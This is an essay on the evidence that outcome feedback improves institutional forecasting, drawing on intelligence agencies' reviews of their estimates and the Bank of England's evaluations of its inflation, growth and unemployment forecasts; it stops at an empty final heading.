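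The study had no control group, so taking the first test may have affected results on the second. But the two sets of questions were matched for difficulty or familiarity, and practice on 40 questions seems unlikely to have caused such a large shift. The pattern also fits Friedman's trial, in which nearly all of the gain came from lower certainty, and the Good Judgment Project's training, which mostly lowered confidence too. People in those trials started out overconfident, so lower confidence helped them.

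The distinction matters for intelligence agencies because their analysts' forecasts are more like the true-or-false statements than the ranges. Suppose an analyst's 70% forecasts come true 85% of the time. Her expected Brier score on them is 0.15. If a course persuades her to say 65% instead, her score worsens to about 0.17, whereas saying 85% would improve it to 0.13. Before an agency tells its staff to be less sure, it needs to know whether they are overconfident or underconfident on the kind of judgment they make at work.

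In the second study, *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, Murphy (1985) revisited an experiment at Zierikzee, in the Netherlands, in which he and Harald Daan had compared weather forecasters' probabilities over two years. The forecasters received feedback on the first year's results before the second year began. Murphy and Daan found calibration feedback effective, as did Murphy and colleagues in another field study of weather forecasters published in 1985.

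These results come from real forecasts by professionals, so they are more relevant to organizations than results from quiz questions about cities. But experience may have contributed as well as feedback, as the title suggests. Forecasters who are new to stating probabilities could improve with a year's practice, and the second year's weather may have been easier to predict. A weather service could separate these explanations by giving half of its forecasters their results after the first year and the other half, the control group, only after the second.

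## Intelligence agencies that checked their own estimates

A few intelligence agencies have checked their own forecasts for years, on questions that mattered to their governments. They had no control groups, so their records can't clearly show what effect the checking had. American agencies spent seven years reviewing their estimates without using numbers, then gave up. A Canadian unit scored its forecasts carefully but seems not to have given its analysts the scores. The best evidence that an agency learned from its mistakes comes from American estimates of which countries would seek nuclear weapons, but it is still uncertain why those estimates improved.

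### The validity studies

In the 1950s the CIA's Office of National Estimates, under Sherman Kent, drafted the joint assessments of the U.S. intelligence agencies. By the end of 1954 it had completed more than 50 post-mortems on them. Analysts used these to look for gaps in their information but did not check whether their estimates had been right.

In April 1955 the heads of the agencies decided to check past estimates. Whenever Kent's office revised an estimate, each contributing agency would send a critique of the old version along with its material for the new one, and the office would combine the critiques into a "validity study". Any agency could also request a study at another time, since some estimates went years without revision. Tying the reviews to revisions was sensible because the criticism arrived just as the office was writing the next forecast. The weakness was that the agencies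 were grading work they had helped to write.

The agencies completed four studies in 1955, 26 in 1956 and 28 in 1957, then about 16 a year until the program faded out in 1962. In all, about 150 studies covered more than 200 estimates. Most had a one- or two-page summary in which the reviewers said whether judgments had held up or whether it was too early to tell. The reviewers gave no counts or percentages, and they had no known common standard for calling a judgment valid.

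Most reviewers concluded that the main judgments had held up. For example, analysts had correctly expected Franco to keep power in Spain. But the reviewers focused mostly on errors and were often candid about them. They wrote that in 1954 analysts had overrated Juan Perón's ability to win back the Argentine army's loyalty and had given too little weight to the navy. The armed forces overthrew him in 1955.

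A study of Algeria shows the drawback of reviewing estimates without numbers. In 1956 analysts saw a "somewhat better than even" chance of a settlement within a year. No settlement came, and the reviewers called the estimate incorrect. They blamed an overestimate of France's willingness to face the situation, a failure to foresee the French government's turn to the right, and the unexpected intervention at Suez. But if "somewhat better than even" meant 55%, analysts should expect to be wrong on 45% of such calls. The Brier score for this miss would be 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The causes the reviewers named may be real, but they probably looked for them only because no settlement came.

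Reviewers often could not judge whether an estimate had been right. Analysts had expected Brazil to move to the left, but it stayed moderate, partly because the United States decided to give it substantial aid. Reviewers of estimates on India had the same problem in 1961. Kent recalled that reviewers could judge forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth or the date of a new weapon, but had much less success with anything less tangible.

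The most thorough study was Abbot Smith's 1958 review of more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union. Smith, Kent's deputy, thought the great majority of their judgments were sound, but he named three serious errors. Analysts had not foreseen the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe, or the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. He traced the worst errors to resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. But he saw no recurring tendency that analysts could correct, so it was unclear what they should do differently.

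Analysts apparently still had this habit a generation later. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an intelligence analyst's article in a CIA journal, describes a panel that the CIA's director formed in 1983 to study estimates that had preceded major surprises. The panel blamed a "prejudice toward continuity", but anyone who studies only the estimates made before surprises will find analysts who expected too little change. Most years resemble the year before, so an office that tried to correct this prejudice might have predicted many upheavals that never came. To know whether analysts expected too little change, a reviewer would have to compare how often they predicted change with how often it happened. The validity studies did not record these frequencies.

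### Why the studies ended

Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed at its failure to do a more convincing job and "much relieved" when the agency heads let the studies lapse. Smith gave the fullest explanation in 1969. He blamed the number of judgments, the easiness of most of them, and the difficulty of saying when an estimate is wrong. If analysts predict 500 Soviet missiles and there are 510, few people would call that an error, but he saw no obvious point at which a larger gap would become one. Reviewers don't need to draw that line for a forecast of a quantity, because they can record an error of ten missiles and include it in the root mean squared error.

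Smith also argued that a paper can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. His example is the estimate of September 19, 1962, on whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. The estimate discussed the possibility at length and never explicitly called it improbable, but left readers with the clear impression that it was. Smith imagined a better version, in which analysts called the deployment unlikely but so dangerous that the government should prepare for it. He supposed that a scorer would still have marked that version wrong.

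A probability would have partly answered Smith. If the analysts had said 20%, their Brier score on this question would have been a poor 0.64, but a reviewer could have checked whether about one in five of their other 20% warnings came true. A 20% chance would also have given the president a reason to prepare. Most of Smith's objections are to scoring estimates written in prose, and they are much weaker once analysts write down a number and a deadline.

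Smith's attempt at informal scoring shows why such rules matter. Answering a senator who had accused the agencies of underestimating Soviet arms, he listed when analysts had expected various weapons and when the weapons appeared. He concluded that no important system had arrived without advance notice, and that when forecast dates were wrong, they were usually too early. His list supports the claim about notice much better than the claim about dates. Soviet medium jet bombers and missile defenses did arrive later than forecast. But analysts had expected an intercontinental missile in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and it came in 1960. The successful forecast of heavy bombers rested on a sighting of one aircraft of a type that nobody saw again. Smith chose the weapons himself, and he admitted that a critic with another list could probably have reached a different verdict.

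Later reviewers made little more progress. In 1972 an official reexamined the main estimates of 1967 and found no serious deficiencies, but gave no overall accuracy figure. Later in the decade, officials kept a running score of political forecasts for a year and could not decide whether half of them were right. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an article about Kent's office, concludes that its estimates were often wrong, while most people who wrote the validity studies thought them sound. Seven years of reviews produced no figures that could settle the disagreement or show whether the estimates had improved.

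### Estimates of who would seek nuclear weapons

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller translated the analysts' words into probabilities and counted an assessment as correct if analysts had given an event more than a 50% chance and it happened in the stated period, or less than a 50% chance and it did not. The table draws on the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*.

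| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments clear enough to test | 43 | 156 |
| Share correct | 49% | 87% |
| Share correct when analysts predicted that a country would seek weapons | 44% | 84% |
| Share correct when analysts predicted that it would not | 64% | 88% |

Calibration also improved. Only 43% of the 14 outcomes that analysts treated as certain in 1957–58 happened, compared with 94% of 31 in 1960–66. When Miller used another researcher's list of which countries had pursued weapons, the Brier score still fell from 0.381 to 0.147. A single estimate from 1974 was about as good as those of the 1960s, so the improvement seems to have lasted.

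Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and tests several other explanations in the appendix. Accuracy still rose by about 40 percentage points after Miller controlled for which countries analysts assessed, which suggests that they hadn't just moved on to easier ones. The share of assessments too vague to test fell from about a quarter in the 1950s to about a fifth in the 1960s, so the later estimates probably didn't look more accurate just because only the safest judgments were clear enough to test.

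Accuracy jumped from 56% in 1958 to 92% in 1960, and that timing counts against two political explanations. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more than Eisenhower about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but Kennedy didn't take office until January 1961. Later that month, an official post-mortem on Israel's secret program called for better intelligence on the subject. The partial nuclear test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came later still, in 1963 and 1968. Those agreements might also have helped analysts mainly by persuading them that few countries would build weapons, which would not readily explain why their positive predictions improved too.

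Two other explanations, staff changes and spy satellites, are harder to dismiss. Of the 13 people on the board that supervised the estimates in 1957, eight were on it in 1958 and eight in 1960, when accuracy rose sharply, which suggests that new leadership was not the cause. However, Miller had no data on the lower-level analysts, who may have mattered more. American spy satellites began work in 1959, but their known nuclear targets included only two countries that analysts had assessed both before and after 1958. The assessments got better for China and worse for Israel. Photographs of a reactor also reveal little about how a government intends to use it.

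The appendix shows that almost all of the improvement came from countries that the agencies had named as intelligence targets in 1958. The Brier score for these countries fell from 0.520, about twice as bad as saying 50% every time, to 0.065. A forecaster who always stated the overall rate for the period would have scored 0.243 and then 0.230. The gain on other countries was small enough to be luck. The simplest reading is that the agencies recognized what they did not know, collected more information about the target countries, and then forecast them better. That would be learning, and it fits the laboratory finding that people improve their discrimination when they learn more about a subject. But the agencies did so badly on the target countries at first that some improvement was likely whatever they did.

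An ordinary structured feedback review can't have produced this improvement. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so analysts could not check most of the 1957 forecasts until 1967, but accuracy had already risen by 1960. At most, analysts could see that some countries were not behaving as predicted. The validity studies may have helped them notice, since under the 1955 rules each new estimate should have prompted criticism of the last one. The appendix does not test whether the studies had this effect.

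The evidence is also thinner than the number of assessments suggests, because all 199 come from only seven estimates, and analysts judged West Germany and Japan 20 times each. Seven countries account for 88 of the assessments: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. In the 1950s analysts had wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to each of them at least twice, and much of the improvement came from dropping those claims. Still, the analysts were not simply lucky, since Miller compared their reasoning about West Germany and Japan with later histories and found it mostly right. In 1960 and 1961, for example, they expected doubts about American protection to push West Germany toward a bomb and fear of the Soviet reaction to hold it back.

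### The Canadian scorecard

The Canadian intelligence unit behind the 0.074 Brier score worked very differently from Kent's office. Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, assigned a number to each expression of likelihood, so "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The division recorded the numbers internally, but readers of the finished reports saw only the words. Barnes had already begun tracking outcomes when he met the psychologist David Mandel, who offered to do the statistics, as Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options in 2014.

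Mandel and Barnes examined 3,881 judgments that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those included a numerical probability. Removing unclear outcomes and a few other cases left 1,514 forecasts, 39% of the original judgments. The researchers checked whether these exclusions had made the score look too good. Giving partial credit for unclear outcomes worsened the score from 0.074 to 0.090, and treating words such as "could" and "might" as 50% forecasts worsened it to 0.097, but both are still good scores.

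Analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. But Mandel and Barnes had no benchmark forecast for the same events, so part of the good score may reflect easy questions. They found that the unit did far better than the political experts Tetlock had studied, but those experts had answered different questions. In Policy Options, Mandel warned against claiming a clear victory for the intelligence community.

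The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident, especially on harder and more important forecasts. In laboratory studies, harder questions usually push people toward overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow more cautious when the stakes are high because they must defend their judgments to skeptical managers and officials.

Underconfidence of this kind is easy to correct mechanically. The researchers converted each probability *f* into a more extreme one, *t*, with the formula

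*t* = *f*^*a* ÷ (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*)

where *a* is a number that they chose to fit the data. This raises the odds to the power *a*. The best value was 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power of 2.2 is about 11.2, so the corrected odds are about 11 to 1, or 92%. A forecast of 60% becomes 71%, and 50% stays where it is.

The correction cut calibration error from 0.016 to 0.0018, which reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. It did not improve discrimination. The Brier score would have fallen from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes also tried a version that a working office could use, rounding each corrected number to the nearest value on the unit's scale. The 75% forecasts became 90% and the 90% forecasts became 100%. This version did almost as well, with a calibration error of 0.0021.

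An agency should be careful with that last step. Restating 90% as 100% improves the expected Brier score only if more than 95% of those forecasts come true, and a reader who hears that something is certain may stop preparing for the alternative. The researchers also tested the formula on the same forecasts they used to fit it, but this probably exaggerated the gain only slightly, because the formula had one adjustable number and there were more than 1,500 forecasts. The correction would do more damage if analysts became bolder after learning about it, because the office would then be correcting an error they no longer made. Mandel and Barnes also note that experienced readers may already adjust for the analysts' caution, in which case it would be corrected twice.

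The Canadian program provides little evidence on whether feedback improves forecasts, because neither the 2014 study nor its successor compares forecasts made before and after analysts saw their scores. Mandel and Barnes describe the analysts as working without systematic feedback and suggest that receiving it could sharpen their forecasts. Mandel's account in Policy Options describes using the recorded numbers to remind analysts what their words meant and to measure accuracy, but does not mention showing analysts their results. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and again found high accuracy and significant underconfidence. They recommend that agencies track accuracy to support organizational learning. The program shows that an agency can score its forecasts and find an unexpected bias, but not whether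 analysts would have corrected that bias themselves.

### Words that nobody can score

Mandel and Irwin report that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy. One reason is that analysts prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, U.S. military planners put the chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement, though the general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand that the odds were poor.

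According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, British analysts use set terms such as "unlikely" instead of numbers so that readers don't think the judgments are more precise than they are. A published yardstick gives a rough probability range for each term. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, reports Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts disliked giving numbers because they found them hard to calculate and feared that they would mislead. These worries are reasonable, but they concern what readers see. Any agency with a yardstick could still record the middle of each range for internal use, much as Barnes's division did with its numbers. Words can also mislead, since Mandel and Irwin found that the Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate when readers interpreted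 the terms for themselves.

Researchers can score vague forecasts after the fact, with some effort. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) asked several people to read a report and estimate the probability its wording implied. For instance, analysts had written in 2007 that outside powers were not likely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Five readers took this to mean a probability between 70% and 85%, close enough to average. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. On this item, one expert said the forecast was false, and another could not answer.

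Lehner and colleagues applied the method to ten published documents, including the declassified conclusions of two U.S. national estimates, and could determine whether 144 forecasts came true. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. For example, 28 of the 34 forecasts that readers put at about 80% came true (82%). Because the other eight documents came from commercial publishers, the result does not show how accurate intelligence agencies are.

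Some analysts told the researchers that accuracy is impossible to measure, because governments act on forecasts and so may change the outcome, and because the truth often stays hidden. Others thought measuring it undesirable, since good reasoning can lead to a wrong forecast and bad reasoning to a right one. Many preferred to review the quality of each analysis and draw lessons from that. Lehner and colleagues reply that professionals who rely on such reviews often learn things that are false. Police investigators, for example, are confident that they can spot liars, but in experiments they do no better than untrained students. Vague language makes false lessons more likely. The researchers suspect that an analyst who wrote that something "could" happen will later remember having thought it probable if it happened and improbable if it did not. No one has tested this directly on analysts,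 but studies of hindsight give reason to expect it.

### The prediction market and the reports

From 2010, U.S. intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded points on questions such as whether a country would test a weapon by a certain date, and the price served as the group's probability. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 high-quality intelligence reports, posted them on the market, and asked five experienced analysts what probability the reports implied for each one. The analysts also gave their own probabilities before and after reading the reports.

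Using the researchers' data, Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, calculated Brier scores for each kind of forecast.

| Source of the probability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. The market's questions went up weeks after the reports were published, so participants had fresher news, and they considered whether this alone explained the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank.

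Mandel objected that the comparison depended on the readers. Before they read the reports, their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Afterward they were slightly more accurate than the market's, though that advantage could be chance. Their interpretations of the reports correlated with their own opinions at 0.52. He concluded that the study might have measured five people struggling with a difficult task instead of the accuracy of the reports. In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered that some correlation is inevitable. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast will have two very similar lists, because summer is warmer than winter. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's interpretations with the other readers' opinions. That correlation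 was 0.26, compared with 0.43 for a reader's own opinions, so they estimated that bias explained only about 12% of the variation.

This reply seems right about the size of the bias, but the comparison still isn't a good test of the analysts. Lehner and Stastny say they meant to judge the reports as readers understood them, and by that standard the reports scored no better than someone who always says 50%. It is unknown how well the analysts would have scored if they had written down their own numbers. For 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people interpreted, their readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more. An agency can't learn much from comparing such a report with events, because its own staff would disagree about what the forecast was.

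Even if the market had clearly been more accurate, that would not have shown that feedback works. Mandel notes that participants learned how accurate they had been, which could have helped them. But they had also volunteered, chosen their own questions and decided when to update, which analysts writing reports usually can't do.

### Resistance inside the agencies

The market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, and its funding ran out in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals about why the agencies made so little use of the market and of the forecasting methods developed by the Good Judgment Project.

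Sixty percent of the interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics. No agency was responsible for introducing such tools, and analysts gained nothing by using them. One interviewee thought middle managers feared a system that would record their errors. Fifty-six percent mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, some of whom saw little practical difference between a 20% and a 40% chance. Nearly half said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and another 8% that they were hard to understand.

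These percentages are rough. Samotin and colleagues recruited most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and their own research contacts, and inferred the obstacles mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programs permanent. Interviewees may also have been franker about their colleagues' motives than about their own. Still, the answers suggest that better software would not have saved the market. Many interviewees thought the market needed a senior official who would ask to see its forecasts, and 60% favored requiring analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement.

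Some analysts object on principle to scoring forecasts. Bobby W. argues that analysts predict well when current trends continue but can't say when a trend will break, and that they should concentrate on explaining a situation and how it might develop. Policymakers need such explanations. In the market study, readers who moved their forecasts away from a report's apparent conclusion improved them in 32 of 37 cases, presumably because the analysis held useful information that the report's forecast did not reflect. But this is no reason to avoid scoring forecasts, since a record of them would show whether analysts can foresee when trends will break and, if they can't, whether their stated confidence allowed for it.

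The American agencies have since resumed checking their accuracy. By 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, was evaluating the accuracy of the main judgments in a sample of reports each year. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said that year that the agency tracks how its judgments hold up, and that its results look more like fielding percentages in baseball, which are well over 90% for professionals, than batting averages, which are about 25%. But fielding percentages are high largely because most balls are easy to field, and Smith had complained in 1969 that easy judgments similarly raised the accuracy of national estimates.

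## Central banks that publish their forecast errors

Central banks avoid most of the problems intelligence agencies had when they checked their estimates, because the banks forecast in numbers for specific dates and statistical offices publish the outcomes. The Bank of England forecasts inflation, economic growth and unemployment every quarter, up to three years ahead. Outside experts and the Bank's own staff have reviewed its record several times since 2012. The Bank has changed some of its models in response, but several errors lasted through more than one review.

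### Reviews from 2012 to 2024

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. In 2012 the Bank's board, the Court, asked David Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, to review the committee's forecasts. He found that the committee kept predicting too much growth and too little inflation, and that its recent forecasts were slightly worse than those of outsiders, according to Central Banking's *Stockton review finds Bank of England's forecasting ability wanting*. He also criticized the committee for not analyzing its errors systematically and quantitatively, as Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability* reported.

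In its reply, the Bank of England (2013) promised a better yearly evaluation, in which staff would check the main judgments behind each forecast. It refused to produce a separate staff forecast, which it thought might confuse the public, or to collect forecasts from individual committee members. Either would have been a useful benchmark. With a staff forecast, for example, the Bank could have checked whether the committee's changes made forecasts more or less accurate.

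The Court then had an internal evaluation office test forecasts of eleven variables made since 1997. The Bank of England's *Evaluating forecast performance* (2015) found no significant bias in the inflation and growth forecasts over the whole period. Unemployment forecasts did worst. They were usually too high and were less accurate than assuming no change from the latest figure, though mainly because of large errors before 2001. Wage growth forecasts were also too high. Two-year inflation forecasts clustered around the 2% target, which suggested that the committee expected the effects of economic shocks to fade faster than they did. The evaluators called the Bank's monitoring of its errors "episodic" and recommended routine tests.

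In the Bank of England's *The Monetary Policy Committee's response to the Independent Evaluation Office evaluation*, the committee agreed to regular tests and reports to the Court. The evaluators returned in 2018 and concluded that the Bank had carried out all their recommendations. They could not tell how this had affected the forecasts, because too little time had passed and the economy had suffered a large shock in the summer of 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union. Staff now routinely showed the committee forecasts from additional statistical models, but only some members found them helpful, and staff had not made them part of the forecasting process.

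Inflation then rose above 11% in 2022, and the Court commissioned another review from the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank with six other central banks and placed its accuracy "in the middle of the pack". He was more critical of how it produced forecasts. Outdated software and years of makeshift fixes limited the staff's ability to use past errors to improve the models. Each forecast started from the previous one and changed it slightly, and the committee's judgments could "paper over" faults in the models. He recommended that staff identify significant errors and their causes, which is close to what Stockton had asked for twelve years earlier. The Bank had been publishing accounts of its errors about once a year, so the larger problem was that it lacked ways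 to act on this feedback.

### Tests of accuracy, bias and efficiency

The Bank of England responded to that recommendation with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Staff tested forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment made between February 2015 and August 2025.

They measured accuracy by root mean squared error and tested whether any bias was too large to be due to chance. They also tested whether the forecasts were efficient, meaning that they made full use of the information available at the time, so nobody could have predicted their errors. For example, if forecasters raise their inflation forecast a little every quarter for two years, anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next rise, so the forecasters should have made a larger change at the start.

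Staff ran eight such tests on each variable. Some checked whether past revisions predicted later revisions or errors, and others checked whether adding a constant to the forecasts, or multiplying them all by the same factor, would have made them more accurate. At the usual 5% threshold, inflation forecasts failed one test and unemployment forecasts failed seven. Past revisions predicted later ones for both growth and unemployment, as would happen if the committee changed its forecasts only a little at a time.

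A fair comparison with other methods requires real-time data. Statisticians revise economic growth figures for years, so a model that "forecasts" 2019 from today's figures uses information that nobody had in 2019. The staff gave each rival model only the data available on the date of the Bank's own forecast. They measured errors against figures published three years after the event, where these existed. This choice can change the conclusion. For forecasts made since August 2021, the typical error in estimating current-quarter growth was 0.5 percentage points against the first official figures and 1.4 points against later ones. Statisticians do not revise inflation figures, so inflation forecasts don't have this problem.

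The comparison still contains some hindsight because one of the rival models is a version of COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, that staff adopted in February 2025 after improving its treatment of energy prices. This version did about as well as the Bank's published inflation forecasts one year ahead and slightly better at two and three years, but the committee did not have it in 2021.

### Much larger errors, similar relative accuracy

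The table shows results for forecasts one year ahead. Each number in the last three columns is a rival's typical error over 2015–25 divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The simple model predicts each variable from its own recent values.

| | Bank's typical error, 2015–19 (points) | Bank's typical error, 2022–25 (points) | Simple model | COMPASS | Average of outside forecasters |
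|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GDP growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | n/a |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | n/a | 1.1 |

The Bank's typical inflation error was six times as large in 2022–25 as in 2015–19 because the economy became harder to predict. Comparing the Bank with outside forecasters allows for this, since everyone who forecast British inflation in 2021 faced the same war in Ukraine and the same rise in gas prices. Over the decade, the Bank was about as accurate as outside forecasters, or slightly more so.

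The inflation ratios cover the whole decade but mostly reflect the years of high inflation, because squaring makes an error of 3.7 points count 38 times as much as an error of 0.6. A rival could have forecast much better than the Bank in 2015–19 without noticeably changing the ratios.

Competing forecasts can also share the Bank's mistakes. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation. If outside economists assumed the same, a ratio near 1 would hide the error. The simple model offers a partial check, since it contains no theory about expectations. In 2022–25, its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts were too low by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the Bank's, and the two were about equally biased two and three years ahead. But staff had estimated the model on data starting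 in 1997, when inflation was low, so its estimates also implied that rises in inflation soon fade.

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025), an independent study, supports the verdict on inflation. It found that the Bank's inflation forecasts significantly outperformed common statistical benchmarks and were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. The evidence on other variables is less clear. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024) assessed forecasts since late 2011 using the median squared error, which a few very large errors can't dominate. The Bank again beat simple models on inflation. But three years ahead, a simple model's typical error was 24% smaller than the Bank's for wage growth after inflation, and 21% smaller for GDP growth. The Bank's good results on these variables in the 2026 report therefore seem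 to depend partly on how much weight its method gives to the worst years.

### Bad luck or bad models

Bank of England staff re-examined the August 2021 forecast to find out how much of the largest error was bad luck. The forecast had shown inflation peaking at 4.0% at the end of 2021. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. Rerunning the forecast with actual energy prices removed about 4 points of the error. By the staff's usual assumptions, higher prices for other globally traded goods accounted for almost another point. They attributed a further 2 points to those prices having a larger effect than normal.

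This explanation is plausible, but hindsight may have made it look more complete than it is. Staff used the improved treatment of energy for the rerun, and they derived the extra 2 points partly from the same rise in inflation that they were trying to explain. Staff are more critical of the later forecasts. Energy prices and other outside assumptions explain little of the errors in two-year inflation forecasts made since mid-2021. Staff think a likelier cause is that high inflation pushed up wages, which then kept inflation high. This is another case of expecting shocks to fade too quickly, the weakness that the evaluators suspected in 2015. The committee did add its own allowance for persistent inflation, which reduced the errors on average.

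### Whether known biases shrank

In the laboratory, people who saw outcomes made less biased inflation forecasts. If the Bank learned the same way, the biases evaluators reported in 2015 should have shrunk afterward. The table shows the average error of forecasts two years ahead.

| | Evaluators' verdict on 1997–2014 | Average error, 2015–19 (points) | Average error, 2022–25 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
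| Inflation | No significant bias | 0.1 too low | 3.9 too low |
| GDP growth | No significant bias | 0.4 too high | 0.8 too low |
| Wage growth | Too high | 0.8 too high | 3.1 too low |
| Unemployment rate | Too high, mainly before 2001 | 0.8 too high | 0.5 too high |

The unemployment forecasts remained too high. In 2015–19 the forecasts for two years ahead had a bias of 0.8 points and a root mean squared error of 0.9, so the bias accounted for about four-fifths of the average squared error. Wage forecasts also remained too high in those years, probably in part because the Bank kept overestimating how fast productivity would grow. The wage bias then reversed, and the unemployment bias may be reversing too, since unemployment has been higher than forecast since late 2024.

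The 2015 evaluators had suggested comparing each new forecast with a version adjusted for past bias. The Bank's figures allow a rough test of what would have happened if staff had adopted the adjusted version, subtracting the average errors of 2015–19 from the forecasts for 2022–25. For wage growth two years ahead, the root mean squared error was 3.4 points and the bias was 3.1, so the variance of the errors was 3.4² − 3.1² = 1.95. The adjustment would have lowered every forecast by 0.8 points, increasing the bias to 3.9 and the root mean squared error to √(3.9² + 1.95), or about 4.1 points. The table gives the same calculation for each horizon.

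| Forecast horizon | Unemployment error, 2022–25 | With the 2015–19 correction | Wage growth error, 2022–25 | With the 2015–19 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Two years | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Three years | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The correction would have helped slightly in two cases and hurt in four, yet in early 2020 it would have looked like the obvious lesson from the record. A bias that lasts for years therefore does not prove that an institution refuses to learn, since the best response may be to find the cause rather than adjust the forecasts. The evaluators recommended using the adjusted forecasts only to challenge the committee's judgment, which would have done less harm than adopting them.

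The Bank's unemployment forecasts look better when compared with those of outside forecasters. In 2015 the evaluators found that most private forecasters in their sample had predicted unemployment better than the Bank. Over 2015–25 the typical error of outside forecasters was 10% larger than the Bank's one year ahead and 20% larger at two and three years. This is the best sign that the Bank improved after a review, but the review may not have been the cause. The Bank had already begun to catch up in 2013 and 2014. Unemployment was also the worst of the eleven variables, and the worst performer in a group tends to improve somewhat by chance. The simple model still beat the Bank's unemployment forecasts one year ahead.

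### Errors that staff could have predicted

Knowing that a forecast is biased doesn't show what is wrong with the model behind it. Kanngiesser and Willems, who work at the Bank, looked for causes of bias with a method that Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh had used on forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Blanchard and Leigh noticed that eurozone countries for which the IMF predicted more austerity later grew more slowly than it had forecast, and concluded that the IMF had underestimated how much austerity slows growth.

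Kanngiesser and Willems asked a similar question about wages and inflation. They fitted the equation

inflation error = *a* + *b* × forecast of wage growth

where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. If the Bank gave wages the right influence on inflation, *b* should be about zero. If *b* is negative, inflation tended to come in above forecast when the Bank had predicted fast wage growth, so it probably underestimated the effect of wages on prices. They then divided *b* by the share of predicted wage changes that typically came true. If *b* were −0.4 and 80% of predicted changes came true, for example, the corrected figure would be −0.5.

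In forecasts made since November 2011, inflation tended to exceed the forecast two and three years after the Bank predicted higher wage growth, and to fall below forecast after it predicted higher unemployment. Both results suggest that the Bank underestimated how strongly the labor market affects prices. The unemployment result could also mean that the Bank overestimated the level of unemployment at which inflation stays stable. Higher interest rates also seemed to reduce inflation more than the Bank had assumed.

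Staff might not have been able to discover this at the time, because Kanngiesser and Willems fitted the equation to the whole period afterward. When they used all forecasts since 1997, the wage effect was no longer clear and the unemployment result reversed, with the Bank seeming to have overestimated the effect of unemployment on inflation. They suggest that the Bank may have overcorrected its earlier error or that the economy changed. An analyst who applied the method in 2011 might have recommended weakening the forecast's link between unemployment and inflation shortly before it needed to be stronger. Bank staff treat the results as leads for further research, which seems about right.

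### Ranges that were too narrow

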